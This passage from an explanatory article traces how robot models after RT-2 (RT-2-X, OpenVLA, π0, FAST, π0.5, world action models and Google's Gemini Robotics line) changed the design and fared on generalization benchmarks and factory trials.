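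The developers gave no success rates for these tasks, so their list of failures is as informal as the demonstrations. It is still more credible in one respect, because developers have little reason to exaggerate their own model's failures.

Most of the list is unsurprising given the robot data. Of the 735 instructions, 713 (97%) were to pick up an object, move it near another, or put it into or take it out of something. The rest were to stand objects up, knock them over, or open and close drawers. None of these skills resembles wiping or folding. The team blamed the lack of variety in the demonstrations and suggested that robots might learn new skills from other sources such as videos of people.

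The limit on tool use also applies to the rock example. RT-2 identified a rock as a possible hammer and picked it up, which needed only a familiar movement, but hammering a nail with it would have required a new one.

RT-2's trouble with gripping objects by their handles is more revealing, because picking things up was one of its most practised skills. The backbone very probably learned what a handle is from its web data. But the sample instructions from the robot data name whole objects, as in "pick iced tea can", so they don't train the model to connect the name of a part with a place to grip. Web knowledge could help RT-2 choose which object to pick up, but it apparently helped much less with where to hold the object.

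Two failures on the real Language-Table set-up show the difference between understanding and physical control even more clearly. Brohan and colleagues asked the robot to push a red marker to a video game controller and a banana to an apple. Both times it went to the correct object first, so it had understood at least that part of the request. The marker then rolled off the table. The arm touched the banana far from its centre of mass, where a push tends to turn an object instead of moving it straight, and the robot could not control the banana's motion.

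The training data for this set-up contained only a small set of blocks, none of which rolled like a marker or had the long, curved shape of a banana. The ketchup bottle was also new to the robot, yet the robot pushed it to the blue cube, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the failures. Brohan and colleagues suspected that the robot would need demonstrations of pushing a much wider range of objects to learn how each kind moves.

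## How later robot models adopted, changed and tested the approach

Most developers who adopted RT-2's approach kept the pretrained vision-language model but changed how it produces movements. Other researchers have tested whether the resulting models follow instructions or repeat what they have memorized.

### Was RT-2 the first?

DeepMind's Gato, from 2022, took in images and text and produced robot movements as tokens. The single network, with about 1.2 billion parameters, could caption pictures, play Atari games and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Brohan and colleagues, who named the "vision-language-action" category, also applied the phrase to Gato, so by their account RT-2 was not the first such model.

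DeepMind trained Gato from scratch on a mixture of tasks, while RT-2 began as a pretrained VLM. Whether Gato counts as a VLA depends on whether the definition requires a pretrained VLM. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics*, a 2025 review by Kawaharazuka and colleagues, requires only that a model take in visual observations and language instructions and directly generate control commands. That definition includes Gato but excludes SayCan, which chose among ready-made skills. *Correcting Where, Preserving How* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes VLAs more narrowly as fine-tuned versions of pretrained VLMs, and cites RT-2 among the early designs. The narrower definition excludes Gato and gives RT-2 a strong claim to be the first VLA.

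RT-2's influence also spread through companies its authors founded. Karol Hausman, Brian Ichter, Sergey Levine, Chelsea Finn and Quan Vuong were among the founders of Physical Intelligence, a robot-model company that started in 2024 and made several of the main changes to RT-2's design. Another RT-2 author, Pete Florence, co-founded Generalist AI.

### Data from other robots

RT-2-X, the first large extension of RT-2, kept the original design but changed the robot data. The Open X-Embodiment project pooled more than a million recordings from 22 types of robot, and its team trained the 55-billion-parameter version of RT-2 on a selection of this data from nine robot arms.

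RT-2-X averaged 61% on RT-2's original tests in unfamiliar conditions, about the same as RT-2. The extra data made a large difference on a second set of tests, which used Google's robot but required skills found in another robot's data. For example, the robot had to distinguish putting an object near something from putting it on top. RT-2-X succeeded in 75.8% of the trials in this second set and RT-2 in 27.3%. When the team left the Bridge dataset, which contained those skills on a small WidowX arm, out of the training data, RT-2-X's success rate fell to 42.8%. Demonstrations on one robot had therefore helped another robot do new things, which web data alone had not achieved.

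OpenVLA, released in June 2024 by a group that included Stanford and Google DeepMind researchers, showed that the recipe did not need a model as large as RT-2-X. It had 7 billion parameters and used RT-2's method of overwriting 256 rarely used tokens. Its developers published the weights and code, which Google had not done for RT-2, and compared the model with RT-2-X on two real robots:

| Robot | Trials per model | RT-2-X | OpenVLA |
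|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX | 170 | 86 (51%) | 120 (71%) |
| Google's robot | 60 | 47 (78%) | 51 (85%) |

Over all 230 trials, OpenVLA was 16.5 percentage points ahead. Nearly all of that lead came from the WidowX. On Google's robot, OpenVLA had four more successes in 60 trials, a difference that could easily be luck.

The result does not show that smaller models are better, because OpenVLA also learned from more robot recordings (about 970,000, compared with 350,000 for RT-2-X), and its developers had cleaned the data more carefully. For instance, they had removed steps from the Bridge data in which the robot did nothing. RT-2-X still did better on the WidowX tasks that depended most on concepts from the web. The OpenVLA team attributed this to RT-2-X's larger-scale web pretraining and to its co-fine-tuning on web and robot data together, whereas OpenVLA's robot training included no web data.

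### From single tokens to continuous movements

OpenVLA used RT-2's slow method of producing movements, generating one token for each dimension of each movement. It produced about six movements a second on a powerful desktop graphics card. A robot with two arms may have 14 dimensions to control and need 50 commands a second, or 700 tokens per second of motion. Rounding each value to one of 256 bins also limits precision.

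Physical Intelligence's π0 (pronounced "pi-zero"), announced in October 2024, abandoned action tokens. It joined a 3-billion-parameter VLM to a new network of about 300 million parameters, the action expert, which generates a sequence of 50 movements at once. The method is called flow matching. In training, it takes a recorded sequence $A$, draws random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, and mixes them in a random proportion $\tau$ between 0 and 1:

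$$A^\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon$$

The network receives this mixture, the camera images, the instruction and the robot's current posture, and learns to predict $A - \epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the recorded movements. To control a robot, π0 starts with fresh noise and takes ten steps in the directions the network predicts. Suppose a single value should be 2 and the noise starts it at −1. A perfect prediction is 3, so ten steps of 0.3 bring the value to 2. Because π0 refines all 50 movements together, it needs ten passes through the action expert instead of the hundreds needed to write tokens one by one.

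At 50 commands a second, the sequence covered one second. π0 carried out the first half and then generated a new sequence from new images. This let it move smoothly and quickly, but for half a second at a time it did not respond to changes in the scene. The action expert's parameters had no web pretraining, so the design also lacked a feature that Brohan and colleagues had considered critical.

FAST, which Physical Intelligence and university researchers published in January 2025, still represented actions as tokens but used fewer of them. Consecutive movements in a high-speed recording are nearly identical, so a model can predict most tokens well by copying the previous ones, and learns little about the task. FAST instead encodes the whole sequence together. For each dimension of movement, it applies the discrete cosine transform, also used in JPEG images, which expresses a curve as a sum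 of slow and fast waves. Smooth motion consists mostly of slow waves, so many fast-wave values round to zero. A text-compression method then merges common combinations of the remaining numbers into single tokens.

FAST reduced one second of two-armed shirt folding from 700 tokens to about 53, and one second of movement by a single arm, recorded at five movements a second, from 35 to about 20. A version of π0 that used FAST performed about as well as the original and trained up to five times faster. But it took roughly 750 milliseconds to generate a second of motion, compared with about 100 for the original, which used flow matching.

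### Protecting what the backbone knows

Attaching an untrained action expert to a VLM can damage what the VLM learned from the web, a new version of the problem that co-fine-tuning was meant to solve. The action expert makes large errors early in training, and the corrections for those errors also change the VLM's weights.

In May 2025, Physical Intelligence proposed a remedy called knowledge insulation. The action expert uses the backbone's internal representations, but training the action expert does not change the backbone. The backbone learns about robots by predicting FAST tokens, and continues to train on web data. When the robot is running, only the action expert produces movements. The company reported that the method sped up training and made the model better at following instructions.

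Knowledge insulation brings back action tokens and web data, the two main parts of RT-2's training. The backbone learns about movement from the tokens, which no longer have to control the robot.

### Do the models generalize or memorize?

Many developers report results on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. Leading VLAs succeed more than 90% of the time, but the test scenes closely resemble the demonstrations the models were fine-tuned on. A model could score well by recognizing the scene and repeating the movements demonstrated in it.

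Two groups altered the benchmark in October 2025 to test this. LIBERO-PRO changed the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings. Some models that had scored above 90% fell to zero. They made the same grasping movements after the researchers replaced the target with an irrelevant object, and their output stayed the same when the instruction was nonsense. LIBERO-Plus varied seven factors, including the camera angle, lighting and the robot's starting posture. Moderate changes reduced some success rates from 95% to below 30%. Rewording the instructions reduced success rates much less, and further tests suggested this was because the models largely ignored the instructions.

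In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues ran a more precise test. They changed one element of a LIBERO task at a time and kept the rest fixed. Most of the changes recombined things the models had already met in training, such as a familiar object and a familiar destination that had not appeared together. Each model attempted 500 trials of the original tasks and 800 of the altered ones, split equally among four kinds of change:

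| Model | Original tasks | Different destination | Different target object | Unseen object | Different scene | All altered tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6% | 13.5% | 1.5% | 34.5% | 6.5% | 14.0% |
| π0 | 86.0% | 5.0% | 1.5% | 27.0% | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| π0.5 | 94.0% | 40.5% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 41.0% | 39.0% |
| X-VLA | 97.6% | 39.0% | 9.5% | 34.0% | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 94.6% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 28.0% | 0.0% | 13.0% |

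X-VLA and OpenVLA-OFT, a faster, fine-tuned descendant of OpenVLA, tied for first place on the original tasks. π0.5, the successor to π0, did far better than either on the altered tasks, so the original scores would have been a poor guide to the altered ones. Physical Intelligence trained the public version of π0.5 with knowledge insulation, which may have helped, though π0.5 also learned from more varied data than π0.

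All five models did better with an unseen object than with a different target object, which suggests that recognizing new things may not be the main difficulty. The models may be repeating learned movements, which can still work on an unfamiliar object, whereas a new target requires the robot to go somewhere else.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models usually retained the skill of grasping or placing but went to the wrong object or location. They split the probability of success into two factors:

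$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{reaches the right place}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{reaches the right place})$$

If the second factor is 0.9 but the first is only 0.15, the robot succeeds 13.5% of the time despite its skill with the gripper. ReGuide, a program built to test this explanation, finds the correct object, steers the arm near it and then returns control to the unchanged VLA. It raised success on altered tasks by up to 56.8 percentage points in simulation and 75 on a real robot. These gains are good evidence that much of the grasping skill survived, but ReGuide also corrects the arm's posture and monitors what happens afterwards, so not all of the improvement comes from choosing the right place.

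A reasonable objection to all three LIBERO tests is that the benchmark's demonstrations are few and repetitive, so fine-tuning on them may encourage memorization that a broader robot dataset would prevent. Zhang and colleagues blame robot datasets in which objects, destinations and backgrounds appear in fixed combinations. But the weakness also appears outside simulation. The 75-point gain on the real robot means that π0.5 alone succeeded in at most a quarter of the trials in that comparison.

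These studies show that starting with a VLM doesn't guarantee that a robot will use the VLM's knowledge when it moves, though none of them tested RT-2.

### Policies built on video prediction

A rival approach replaces the VLM with a model pretrained to generate video. Developers often call the resulting policies world action models, because they predict both the robot's movements and the next camera images. Unlike captioned photographs, video shows how things move, so pretraining on it could in principle help with one of RT-2's main limitations, that web data gave it no new physical motions.

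DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter model that an NVIDIA-led team introduced in February 2026, is one example. In its developers' tests on real robots, it performed more than twice as well as leading VLAs on new tasks and in new environments. Short videos of people or other robots, without recorded robot commands, also improved its performance on tasks it had not practised. Generating video takes a lot of computation, and the team had to optimize the model extensively to run it seven times a second.

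Another world action model, Cosmos Policy, can predict the outcomes of several possible movements and choose the one with the best expected result. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested in *Spotter* whether such abilities help a robot recover from mistakes. They interrupted Cosmos Policy and π0.5 at failed grasps in simulation and gave each model three more attempts. Each model repaired fewer than one in ten of the failures, even after fine-tuning on examples of recovery. Cosmos Policy's estimates of which movement would work were better than chance in ordinary situations but much less reliable after a failed grasp. It also accepted only the instructions used in its training, so it lacked much of the flexibility with language that motivated RT-2.

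Li and colleagues attributed the problem to training on successful demonstrations, which never show what happens after a failure. RT-2 was also trained in part by imitating only successes. Li and colleagues added a separate VLM to detect and correct mistakes, which raised π0.5's success rate on a real robot from 53% to 83%. Predicting video may teach a policy more about motion, but in this test the policy still needed something else to detect failed grasps.

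### Google's later models

Google DeepMind has also returned to using two models. Its Gemini Robotics line, which began in March 2025, pairs a VLA with an "embodied reasoning" model, a VLM specialized for planning in physical settings. In the September 2025 version, the reasoning model gave the VLA a plain-language instruction for each step (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes the current reasoning model as a "high-level brain" that plans a task and hands the movements to a VLA.

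This partly restores the division that RT-2 removed. The main difference from the earlier arrangement is that the controller is now a VLA with its own web knowledge, so it can interpret instructions that RT-1 could not. The separate reasoning model can also follow a task over several minutes, which RT-2 could not do. When Hansen and Xu's team divided tasks into five levels of progress, the model identified the correct level only 57.4% of the time. It was better at finding the moment of a key event in a video, with 91.3% accuracy.

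VLAs have also become much more capable physically. Parada (2026) introduced Gemini Robotics 2 on 30 July in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. The model can make a humanoid robot walk across a room, pick up a watering can and put it on a low shelf, and it can control a five-fingered hand well enough to tie knots and seal a plastic bag. But The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* noted that, by Google DeepMind's own figures, the robots were still slow and clumsy at the most delicate tasks.

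Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed on 10 November. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, called it the company's most capable VLA. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gave success rates for several tasks from Google DeepMind's evaluation:

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
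| Untie a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |
| Fold trousers | 0% | 40% |

RT-2's developers said it did badly at tool use and folding, among other tasks, so these gains came where the original approach was weakest. Most attempts to fold trousers still failed. The results come from laboratory tests, and the reports do not give the number of trials behind each percentage.

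Google DeepMind also tried the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik, took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and put them into containers in the order the line needed. The reasoning model kept track of the work, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The reported success rate was 96%. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of more training had improved performance considerably, and that performance dropped little in the move to the real line.

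Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) described the project as a proof of concept. The companies did not disclose the number of trials, how long the task took or the pace of the line, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). Without the number of trials, it is unclear how precise the 96% success rate is. With 24 successes in 25 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 80% to 99%, while 960 successes in 1,000 would narrow the range to about 95% to 97%.

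The reports also leave unclear whether 96% refers to single brackets or complete orders. If it refers to single brackets and errors are independent, the robot would fill a container of 20 without a mistake only about 44% of the time ($0.96^{20}$). A factory would also need to know how often a person had to step in, and whether the robot detected its mistakes before the wrong part reached a car.
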